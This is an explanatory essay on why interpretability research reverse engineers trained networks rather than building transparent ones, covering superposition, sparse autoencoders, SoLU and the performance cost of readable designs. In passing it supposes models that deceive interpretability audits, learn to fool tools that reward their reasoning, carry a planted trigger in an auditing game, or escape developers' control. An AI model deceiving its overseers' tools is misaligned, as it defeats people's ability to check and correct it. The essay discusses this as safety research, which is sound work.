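# Why mechanistic interpretability studies trained dense networks instead of designing transparent ones

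## What is the choice between reverse engineering and transparent design?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out the algorithms that neural networks, the systems behind current artificial intelligence, use to compute their answers. Researchers want to know which properties of an input a network detects, how it combines them, and why it produces a particular output. Many do this for safety, since someone who understood a network's algorithm might find a dangerous tendency before it showed in the network's behaviour.

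Researchers can reverse engineer a network that a developer has already trained for performance, working out which algorithm it implements. Or they can make a network interpretable by design, building it under constraints that keep its computation readable. Most safety-minded researchers in the field reverse engineer, though an engineer in another trade might expect them to design for transparency.

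### How a network gets its algorithm

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that operate in parallel form a layer, and each layer passes its results, called activations, to the next. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input, so a French sentence and a line of code produce different activations.

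Developers do not write a language model's weights themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start with random weights, sometimes trillions of them, and have the model predict the next word of a snippet of text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of such steps, the model may write fluent prose, but its developers have chosen only the data, the objective and the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), points out that developers need not understand the mechanisms that training produces and almost never do. In one of its examples, a small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used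 a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

Anyone with a trained model can read every weight and record every activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain. But these numbers don't by themselves explain how the network works, partly because ordinary networks are dense, meaning that each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and almost all of the weights are nonzero.

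The definition counts nonzero weights, so *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classes mixture-of-experts models as "weight-dense", even though people often call them sparse. These models divide their neurons into blocks, called "experts", and run only a few blocks on any one input. Most of their neurons are therefore idle at any moment, but the idle blocks still consist of nonzero weights.

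### A program without source code

The 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A programmer writes source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a string of instructions that a machine can run but a person can hardly read. In Olah's comparison, the network's weights are the binary, the architecture is the processor that runs it, the activations are the contents of memory while it runs, and a neuron or combination of neurons is a variable. But the network has no source code. In his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that training goes straight from an objective to a finished set of weights, without ever producing a readable version.

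The comparison with software explains why people think a network can be reverse engineered. A large network accepts more inputs than anyone could test, so no one can understand it just by listing its responses. The same is true of an operating system, but people can understand one because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what the network does on every input.

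Reverse engineering a network begins with working out what its activations represent. A reader can't interpret the instruction y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and the same is true of a weight, which records only how strongly one activation affects another. Olah's talk gives an example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A small grid of weights between two of its neurons looks like noise. It makes sense once researchers have established that the earlier neuron responds to a dog's head facing right and the later one to a dog's head joined to a neck. The head excites the later neuron if it is where a head should be. Elsewhere in the same network, a car detector uses a window detector for the upper part of its field and a wheel detector for the lower part.

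A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "dog's head facing right". A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out some behaviour. Researchers have struggled to define "feature" more precisely. Defining features as properties that people can name excludes any that networks have discovered and people have not. But if any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a network's representation breaks up, but concedes that this is fuzzy.

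A compiled program has variables because a programmer put them there, but nothing guarantees that a trained network's activations break up into separately understandable pieces. A good deal of evidence suggests that they do, but this is still a hypothesis, and reverse engineering a network depends on it in a way that reverse engineering software does not.

### More features than neurons

If each neuron represented one feature, we could understand a network largely by labelling its neurons. Some neurons do represent a single feature, but many, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions a neuron that responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

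The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. This is possible because a feature doesn't need its own neuron. The activations of a layer with a hundred neurons are a hundred numbers, which define a point in a hundred-dimensional space, and a feature can be any direction in that space. A direction along one axis corresponds to a single neuron, while any other direction corresponds to a pattern across multiple neurons.

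For example, a network might represent three features in two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so the network could represent the features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's vector to the activations. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the activations with the feature's vector, which measures how far the activations point in that direction.

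Suppose only feature A is present, so the activations are spoke A. The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are each the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −1/2. These negative readings are interference, since B and C are absent and should read zero. A ReLU sets both to zero, so the network recovers its input exactly.

When A and B are both present, each one's reading is its own 1 plus the −1/2 that the other contributes, or 1/2. C's reading is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. So the network still picks out the right two features, but at half their proper strength. If all three are present, the spokes cancel out, and the activations are the same as when no feature is present.

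Superposition reduces the error when features are rare, because they then seldom coincide. Suppose each feature is present on one input in twenty, independently of the others, and the error is the squared gap between the true values (1 for present, 0 for absent) and the readings. The three-spoke arrangement then has an average error of about 0.004 per input. A network that gave A and B a dimension each and ignored C would have an error of 1 whenever C was present, which averages 0.05 per input, more than twelve times as much. But if each feature is present on half of all inputs, the average error is about 0.56 for the three-spoke arrangement and 0.5 for the network that ignores C.

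Small trained networks behave the same way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave networks artificial features whose frequency they could set. When the features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes, such as a triangle for three equal features in two dimensions and a regular pentagon for five. Networks without a ReLU never packed in extra features. Language is full of rare features (the name of a moderately known researcher may come up less than once in a million words), which is a reason to expect a great deal of superposition in language models. But this is still an inference for large models, because the toy networks prove only that superposition can occur.

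The choice matters for safety because nobody can list a trained dense network's features by going through its neurons one by one. To claim that a model contains no circuit for deliberate deception, for example, one would want a complete list of its features.

The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to produce it. This is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a few active features out of many. In the notation of Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, it computes

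x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

where x is the list of activations and x̂ the reconstruction. The matrix W_enc turns x into a much longer list of candidate features, TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and W_dec builds the activations up again from the survivors, one direction for each (the b terms are constant offsets). Training pushes x̂ towards x. Since the candidates far outnumber the neurons, features that had to share neurons can each have an entry of their own.

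In an ordinary model, nobody can check whether these entries are the units the model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues built a small model in which the units of one kind of layer are known, so they could check. They gave a sparse autoencoder the right number of entries and the right K, and it reproduced such a layer's output with an error of under 4 per cent. But the directions it found matched the true ones poorly, with an average similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, a related tool that imitates the layer's whole computation from input to output, reached 0.709. This result comes from one layer of one tiny model, but it shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's output accurately while using the wrong directions.

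### Decode the model, or constrain it

Someone who wants a readable network can therefore decode it after training, or change the architecture or the training so that less decoding is needed. Decoding a trained model does not reduce its performance, but it has to deal with whatever superposition training has produced. *Softmax Linear Units*, named after an activation function meant to discourage polysemantic neurons, describes interpretability researchers, in Olah's terms, as reverse engineers who can also be the hardware designers and decide what processor the program runs on.

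In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of the design approach, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a method as design if its readable components lie on the path by which the model computes its output, so that changing them changes the answer. A sparse autoencoder fails this test because it is separate from the model and approximates it. A concept bottleneck model passes because it scores an input on a set of concepts that people have named and computes its answer from those scores alone. Some versions add a side channel that carries unnamed information around the concepts, because the strict version discards too much information. Gao, Meng and colleagues count these hybrids as designs too, but acknowledge that they make the distinction less clear.

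The distinction between the two approaches blurs beyond hybrids too, because almost any network of useful size still has to be interpreted, even if its design is constrained. A person can simply read a short decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, but the model that Korznikov and colleagues built still needs interpreting. It is a five-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that writes children's stories. In each layer only 8 of 8,192 neurons may be active at once, which pushes each neuron to specialise and makes it easier to describe. When another language model wrote a description of a neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron, it was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model of equal predictive skill and 50 per cent for guessing.

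But the researchers still had to find out what the model does. They took a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, which stops just before "eat", and ranked the neurons by their effect on that word. They then searched for the smallest set of neurons that could still predict it and found a circuit of 11. On its own, the circuit gave "eat" 95 per cent of the probability that the full model gave it. The researchers labelled these neurons and tested the labels by changing the neurons' values. When they made the hunger neuron strongly negative, the model predicted verbs such as "spin" and "point" instead of "eat". This work was still reverse engineering, although the network was built to make it easier. Transformers whose weights are mostly zero also need reverse engineering. The zeros need no explanation, but, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*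 (2026) notes, the remaining weights do.

Reverse engineering and transparent design are the ends of a range. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps (break the network into parts, describe what each part does, test the descriptions). They place the design of more readable models under the first step, as a way to get parts that separate more cleanly. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes three options along the same range: train models without superposition, decode ordinary models afterwards, or reduce superposition somewhat in training and decode the remainder. Elhage and colleagues thought all three were feasible for anyone who did not need a competitive model, meaning one that matches the performance of ordinary models at a similar cost. They thought all three would be very difficult for modern language models.

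Defenders of reverse engineering give three reasons why it has received most of the effort. A model designed to be readable may not stay competitive, in which case developers would keep deploying unreadable ones. Interpretability researchers rarely choose the architecture of the most important models, so they have to study what others train. And a network that trains freely may learn abstractions that people have not thought of, for instance about how proteins fold. A design limited to familiar concepts could prevent the network from learning them.

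## How did the field come to study trained networks?

In November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which described how Olah expected looking inside neural networks to make AI safer. Nobody had properly written this down before. Olah had spent years studying image-recognition networks this way and was then leading the Clarity team, an interpretability group at OpenAI. Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

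### Understanding first, design later

Hubinger described four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance: auditing, deliberate design, feedback on a model's reasoning, and microscopes.

In an audit, researchers use interpretability tools to find out what a model has learned before its developer releases it. If the model has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, the developer discards it and trains another. The Clarity team was practising with an "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another researcher has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger noted that an audit might fail if the model was actively trying to deceive the tools. Auditing was the use of interpretability that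 Olah cared about most, and it requires a trained network to examine, so it already pointed towards studying trained models.

Olah next argued for deliberate design, complaining that people in machine learning made progress by trying techniques on benchmarks and keeping whatever worked. With much better tools, they might see why a model worked, use that to design the next one, and know more about how it could fail. He compared this to bridge building, where someone who has only ever seen people pile up wood won't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but someone who has seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure will notice when nobody has done the analysis.

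Olah ranked design above everything except auditing, but he thought it had to wait for tools that researchers would first develop on existing networks. He was describing engineers who understand their networks, not networks constrained to stay readable. He accepted that such understanding could also speed up AI, at least if people who had it could design better models than an automated search could, but he expected the benefits to outweigh this.

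Interpretability could also change training. Developers normally reward a model for its answers, but with good tools they could also reward it for how it reached them. A model trained this way may learn to fool the tools. The microscope, a model that people inspect for what it has learned but never let act, came last because Olah doubted that it could compete with models that act.

All of this depended on trained networks being readable, which many people in AI safety doubted. Olah thought that with enough effort, if necessary by inspecting every neuron, researchers could turn a network back into code that people can understand, even if the code was as long as an operating system's. He also theorized that the task would not simply get harder as networks improved. In his view, very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat bigger ones are hard to read because they lack the capacity to represent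 the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Even better models should have crisper concepts, and Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less capable image network. He expected this improvement to continue until around human-level performance, when concepts would stay crisp but become alien.

If that theory is right, nobody needs to give up much for a readable design, because improving performance will also make networks more readable, at least for a while. If it is wrong, reverse engineering gets harder with each generation of models, and the case for designing transparent networks gets stronger.

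Olah also wanted to change who did the research and what they got credit for. Machine-learning researchers built careers on beating benchmarks, so he had founded *Distill*, a journal that published work on understanding models. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits and pathways in living things. These scientists study systems they did not build, so a field that recruits them will probably approach networks the same way.

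From March 2020 to April 2021, *Distill* ran a series of articles on circuits in image networks. In 2021 Olah wrote part of a call for proposals for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He asked for work towards reverse engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch unanticipated safety problems. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) agrees with nearly all of this and, if anything, puts slightly more emphasis than Olah on understanding a tiny part of a network in extreme detail. Its author had become much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years and gave Olah a lot of the credit.

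### An activation function for cleaner neurons

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability researchers publish, was inspired by the *Distill* series and applied its approach to language models. In December 2021 the researchers reverse engineered transformers with one or two layers, but these models had only attention layers, which move information between words. Ordinary transformers also have feedforward layers, which contain their neurons. Despite a lot of effort, the researchers had learned very little about even the first feedforward layer of any model, because so many of the neurons were polysemantic.

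In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues guessed that preventing superposition, if possible at all, would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. So in 2022, a team of reverse engineers turned to designing networks before they had the understanding that was supposed to precede design.

They changed the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Many transformers use the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each neuron computes its GeLU without regard to the other neurons. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides every result by the total, so that the results add up to 1. They called the new function a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

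SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums for the whole layer, and the asterisk means that each entry is multiplied by its own softmax value. The neurons now compete, because a large entry takes most of the total and leaves little for the others. Elhage and colleagues gave three small examples:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

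In the first example, the large entries suppress the small ones. The other two show why this should discourage superposition. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This is true even when the features are equally strong. The vectors (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have length 4, but SoLU shortens the first to 1 and the second only to about 3.8. A network can therefore produce a stronger signal for a feature by giving it its own neuron.

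SoLU seemed to work, but with no other change, a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues doubted that companies would accept such a loss, given that the largest models already cost millions of dollars to train.

They then found that adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU restored the performance. A LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation, so that every list comes out at the same scale. With it, SoLU models of every size performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times as big, a difference that is probably noise, and took less than 1 per cent longer to train.

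### The blinded test

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret by comparing SoLU models with ordinary ones in five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They took 60 neurons from each of the ten models, and several of the researchers evaluated them without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, an evaluator read about 20 passages that activated it strongly and spent a minute or two looking for a common theme. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. The evaluators also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer control model, which had the extra LayerNorm but not the SoLU.

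In the four smaller model sizes, the proportion of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. With 240 neurons in each group, that increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in the 64-layer model the proportion rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, or from 20 to 25 neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. The control model scored about halfway between the ordinary 16-layer model and the SoLU one, so the LayerNorm may have produced some of the improvement by itself.

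Elhage and colleagues did not know why the largest model gained so little. Its neurons may have represented more sophisticated concepts, which would take longer than two minutes to recognise, or something about very deep networks may have weakened the effect. They took the result as a warning that ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones.

The results for the ordinary models are also relevant to Olah's theory that better networks have crisper concepts. Evaluators could interpret about a third of the neurons in a one-layer model and about the same share in a model with 50 billion parameters. Neurons therefore showed no sign of becoming easier to interpret as models improved, although the concepts could have become crisper in a way that a quick look would miss.

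### What the LayerNorm let back in

The restored performance should have been good news, but Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that the LayerNorm had restored it by undoing part of what SoLU did. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network represents a feature by the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), spread over four neurons. The softmax of this list is about (0.44, 0.06, 0.44, 0.06), so

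SoLU(1, −1, 1, −1) ≈ (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06)

The pattern has shrunk to less than a third of its original length, as intended. The four new numbers have a mean of 0.19, and each lies 0.25 above or below it, so their standard deviation is 0.25. But the LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1), so the later layers receive the feature in full. Researchers who look at the neurons before the LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, see only faint activity that they might well ignore.

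The rescue fails when a feature with its own neuron is also present. Adding (4, 0, 0, 0) to the same pattern gives (5, −1, 1, −1). After the SoLU and the LayerNorm, this becomes roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58), while (4, 0, 0, 0) alone would have given (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The spread-out feature has almost disappeared. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that a SoLU model has two tiers of features. Those with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when none of the first kind is present.

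There is also a more general problem. The softmax divides every entry by the same total, and dividing a whole list by a positive number makes no difference to what comes out of a LayerNorm. So, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out,

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

where LN stands for the LayerNorm. The competition between neurons, in the sense of a shared total that they divide among themselves, changes the activations that researchers inspect but not what the network computes. A network with a plain exponential in place of the softmax would behave identically.

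One of the researchers looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among the passages that activated the neuron weakly, many more were unrelated to left or right after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and he knew which passages were which, so his judgement may have been biased, but the group thought the effect was too striking to be an illusion. They concluded that SoLU made some features much easier to study but may have made others harder to find than in an ordinary model, so someone who looked only at the clean neurons could wrongly believe that they understood everything.

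They later lost confidence in the test too. In a caveat added after publication, they explained that the passages that activate a neuron strongly show only whether it has a single meaning when it is strongly active. They had hoped that this would usually predict whether the neuron had a single meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least once someone optimises for strong activations that look clean. SoLU comes close to doing this, since it amplifies the strongest feature and pushes the rest into the faint activity that the test ignored. One evaluator, who was less willing to ignore small activations, rated only about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons interpretable, while the other two rated about 40 per cent interpretable. All three rated about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons interpretable.

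The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore real, but it measures the share of neurons with a recognisable strongest meaning and does not show that the models contained less superposition. If anything, the drop in performance and its recovery suggest that superposition helps the network and that training will produce it where possible. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

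Even so, the group considered SoLU an improvement. It let them explain neurons in early layers that they could not explain before, including three that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. In June 2022 they were still arguing for designing readable architectures. They called the search for such architectures urgent because training runs were getting longer and it would help to know the right choices in advance.

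### The price of prevention and the price of decoding

That September, *Toy Models of Superposition* compared ways of dealing with superposition. Preventing it in a toy network is easy with a training penalty proportional to the total activation of the neurons. The network then stops representing features below a certain importance, so it makes larger errors. A language model has a huge number of rare features, so its drop in performance could be severe. A model with superposition might perform as well as a much bigger model without it.

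Elhage and colleagues saw a possible way to avoid superposition, because the compute a model uses depends on how much arithmetic it does, not on how many neurons it has. In a standard network the two grow together, since every neuron computes something on every input. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its neurons idle on any given input, since a neuron for German need not run on French text. In the extreme case, only active neurons would use compute. A neuron that serves five features could then become five neurons with one feature each, using no extra compute, since each would run only when its own feature was present. Elhage and colleagues thought this extreme case too optimistic, but they concluded from it that a competitive model without superposition was still plausible.

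Decoding doesn't reduce a network's performance, but Elhage and colleagues listed four difficulties with it. Nobody knows how many features there are. The features a decoder recovers are "virtual neurons", which are not part of the network's visible structure. The calculation would be enormous for a large model, since it might have to break down the activity of millions of neurons across billions of words into a thousand times as many features as neurons. And the superposition is already fixed by the time decoding starts, whereas during training the interference between features at least pushes the network towards having less of it.

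They also thought a model without superposition would be useful even if it performed badly, because researchers could read its features from individual neurons and use them to test their methods.

Two months later, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that polysemanticity could be prevented with surprisingly little sacrifice. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, unlike a polysemantic one. They invented 512 features, each present in one input in 64, so an average input contained eight of them. A fixed random mixture compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 neurons had to recover the original values.

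Networks that differed only in their learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, reached the same accuracy in different ways. With a low learning rate, many neurons responded to most of the features. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one dedicated neuron each, 5 had two each, and the remaining 4 had neurons that were nearly dedicated.

Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the clean neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's weighted sum, so a neuron with a negative bias does not fire until its input passes a threshold. This is useful when features interfere with one another, because a weak signal is probably a side effect of some other feature. They tried starting every neuron with a bias of about −1. No neuron would then fire and training would never begin, so they also let the biases drift slowly towards zero until some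 neurons fired. This produced mostly clean neurons at every learning rate they tested, with no loss of accuracy.

Jermyn and colleagues were also able to reverse engineer these networks. A single clean neuron does not respond to small values of its feature and estimates large ones. A second neuron for the same feature makes the estimate more accurate. The remaining neurons, about 65 of them, were polysemantic and simply raised every output slightly in proportion to its input. But the researchers could not work out what the most polysemantic networks were doing, although they had invented every feature themselves and had only one layer of neurons to explain. This is a strong point in favour of design, because a small change to the training determined whether people could understand the resulting network, even when it was equally good at the task.

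The more monosemantic networks performed slightly better than the others when they had more neurons than features, but slightly worse when they had between 256 and 512 neurons for the 512 features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggested that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, help a network compensate for having too few neurons. Because more neurons require more computation, they tried to reduce it by removing connections at random. Removing even a modest share hurt accuracy so much that dense layers performed better with the same amount of computation. They also tried the SoLU activation function, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

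### Why sparse activations were not enough

Jermyn and Schiefer later worked on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which reports that the Anthropic team had explored prevention, decoding and mixtures of the two since *Toy Models*. The team had expected a model without superposition to perform badly, but wanted one for research. After a good deal of work, they concluded that prevention was "more fundamentally non-viable".

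Researchers tried to make activations sparse during training, so that few neurons were active at a time. In the extreme case, they allowed only one active neuron in a layer. Such a layer cannot contain superposition, which requires features to share patterns of several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

Bricken and colleagues explained this with a small example, in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines the next word, so A is always followed by the word a, B by b, C by c and D by d. The model assigns probabilities to the four words based only on whether the neuron is on. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word, so the loss is zero when p is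 1.

Suppose the neuron responds only to A. When it is on, which is a quarter of the time, the model predicts a with certainty and has no loss. When it is off, the model knows only that the word is b, c or d. It gives each a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. The average is

(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose the neuron responds to both A and B. When it is on, the model gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each, and when it is off, the model gives c and d 1/2 each. The loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favor the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron.

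Cross-entropy loss rewards a neuron for how much information it gives the rest of the model, and nothing in the loss rewards it for having one meaning. This is like twenty questions, where a question that splits the possibilities evenly gives more information, on average, than one that singles out a quarter of them.

The result depends on the loss function. Suppose the same model were trained on squared error instead, with a target of 1 for the correct word and 0 for the other three. The neuron for A would have no error when it was on and an error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 when it was off. Since it would be off for three of the four words, its average error would be 1/2. The neuron for A and B would have the same average, because its error would always be (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Jermyn and colleagues had used squared error in all their tasks, which may be part of why clean neurons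 had hurt performance so little. Bricken and colleagues noted that language models aren't trained on squared error, and they concluded that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model.

In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Calling this mixture one feature would make the neuron monosemantic in name only and be no more helpful than calling "car or cat" a feature.

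A better objection is that the example gives the model far too few neurons. With four neurons, only one of which could be on at a time, the model could give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero. The argument therefore shows that a network with too few neurons will make them polysemantic even when sparse activations rule out superposition. Language models almost certainly have too few neurons in this sense, so the argument matters in practice. But it supports the conclusion that sparse activations will not make every neuron monosemantic much better than it supports giving up on design. Sparse activations could still make neurons considerably less polysemantic, as they did in Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 transformer. Bricken and colleagues' example also does not address sparse weights, which Jermyn and colleagues had tried only in the crudest form, by deleting connections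 at random before training.

### The turn to sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues turned to decoding, and they chose sparse autoencoders partly because of the same reasoning about loss functions. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations. The language model still trains on cross-entropy, which pushes its neurons to take on several meanings, but researchers train the autoencoder on squared error, which does not put that pressure on its entries. The autoencoder can also have as many entries as its designers want. Jermyn and colleagues had found that clean neurons need width, and widening a separate autoencoder takes much less compute than widening the language model.

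Finding a set of directions that can rebuild each activation from only a few of them is called dictionary learning, and mathematicians had studied it for decades. Bricken and colleagues tried several methods more powerful than the autoencoder but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of examples. They were also concerned that a very strong method might extract information that no later layer could use, which researchers would then mistake for part of the network's algorithm. The autoencoder is built much like a feedforward layer, so it should be able to recover about as much as the network can.

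*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that its researchers could not already explain. The training penalized the total activity of the autoencoders' hidden units to keep most of them at zero. Superposition is useful only if features are rarely active, so each activation should be the sum of a few feature directions, and a method that looks for such sums ought to find those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which other researchers had published a month earlier, makes the same argument.

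The difficulties listed in 2022 remained. Since nobody knew how many features the 512 neurons represented, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 entries, and concentrated on one with 4,096. They also spent a long time looking for a metric that would show whether an autoencoder had found the right features, but none was satisfactory. With a language model without superposition, they could have measured this by comparing the autoencoder's entries with features they already knew. Elhage and colleagues had wanted such a model as a research tool in 2022, but the team had stopped trying to build one.

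## Would a transparent model stay competitive?

By 2023 the Anthropic team had given up on preventing superposition. People in AI also had a more general reason to expect designed networks to fall behind. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

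### The bitter lesson

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount they can use were fixed, in which case building in what they know about a problem is one of the few ways to improve a method. This works at first, and they find it satisfying. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge tends to make the method worse at using it.

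Sutton's cases come from chess, Go, speech and vision. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people play. Go followed about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which were statistical and did much more computation. In vision, researchers had programs look for edges, simple solids called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features, hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced all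 of these methods.

Sutton concluded that people should build into AI systems only the methods for discovering things, and leave the discoveries to search and learning. A designer who makes a network use concepts people already have is doing more or less what he warned against.

But Sutton's essay is about performance and never mentions interpretability. He contrasts built-in knowledge with computation, and a method can rely on computation and still be readable, as his chess example shows. The 1997 program relied little on learning. People wrote its search procedure and could read it, even if nobody could follow every position it examined. Sutton also chose his cases as prominent examples of his lesson, so we can't infer from them how often built-in knowledge has remained useful.

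Later in 2019, in the comments under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah called the existing way of doing machine learning and neural architecture search "formidable competitors" to principled design. (In neural architecture search, an algorithm tries out many network designs and keeps those that score best.) He thought principled design needed a lot of progress before it could seriously compete.

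Olah's example was InceptionV1, in which a cluster of neurons in one place detects three-dimensional curvature. Anyone who wanted the network to detect curvature better might add neurons there. But while Olah and his colleagues were working this out, someone else added a lot of new layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

If understanding networks does not yet help people build better ones, it cannot make up for any performance lost by keeping them readable, though Olah was not estimating that loss. He found some comfort in the gap between understanding networks and improving them, because it suggested that interpretability would benefit safety before it sped up AI.

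### From a performance cost to a research strategy

Defenders of reverse engineering can get from this history to their own strategy by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To get a readable model, developers have to train it under constraints that ordinary models do not have.
2. Those constraints cost performance.
3. Developers deploy the models that perform best for the money.
4. The most dangerous models will be among those that perform best.
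5. So the most dangerous models will be unconstrained, and safety work has to apply to them.

Researchers can test the claims about constraints and their effect on performance by training networks. The claim about deployment concerns incentives, which laws and markets can change. The link between danger and performance often goes unstated. Weak models can do harm too, but people who worry about a model deceiving its developers or escaping their control will worry most about capable models.

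The drawback in this argument is an alignment tax, the extra expense or lost performance that a developer accepts for safety. Gao, Meng and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the expressive power a model loses, or the extra human labelling it needs, when its internal variables have to match concepts that people understand.

Whether a readable model's computational overhead grows matters at least as much as how large it is. Suppose a readable model always needs twice as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the price of computation halves every two years. The readable model then stays two years behind. Even a tenfold overhead means a delay of less than seven years. But if the factor increases as models improve, the readable model keeps falling further behind. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually leads to a plateau is a claim that the overhead grows.

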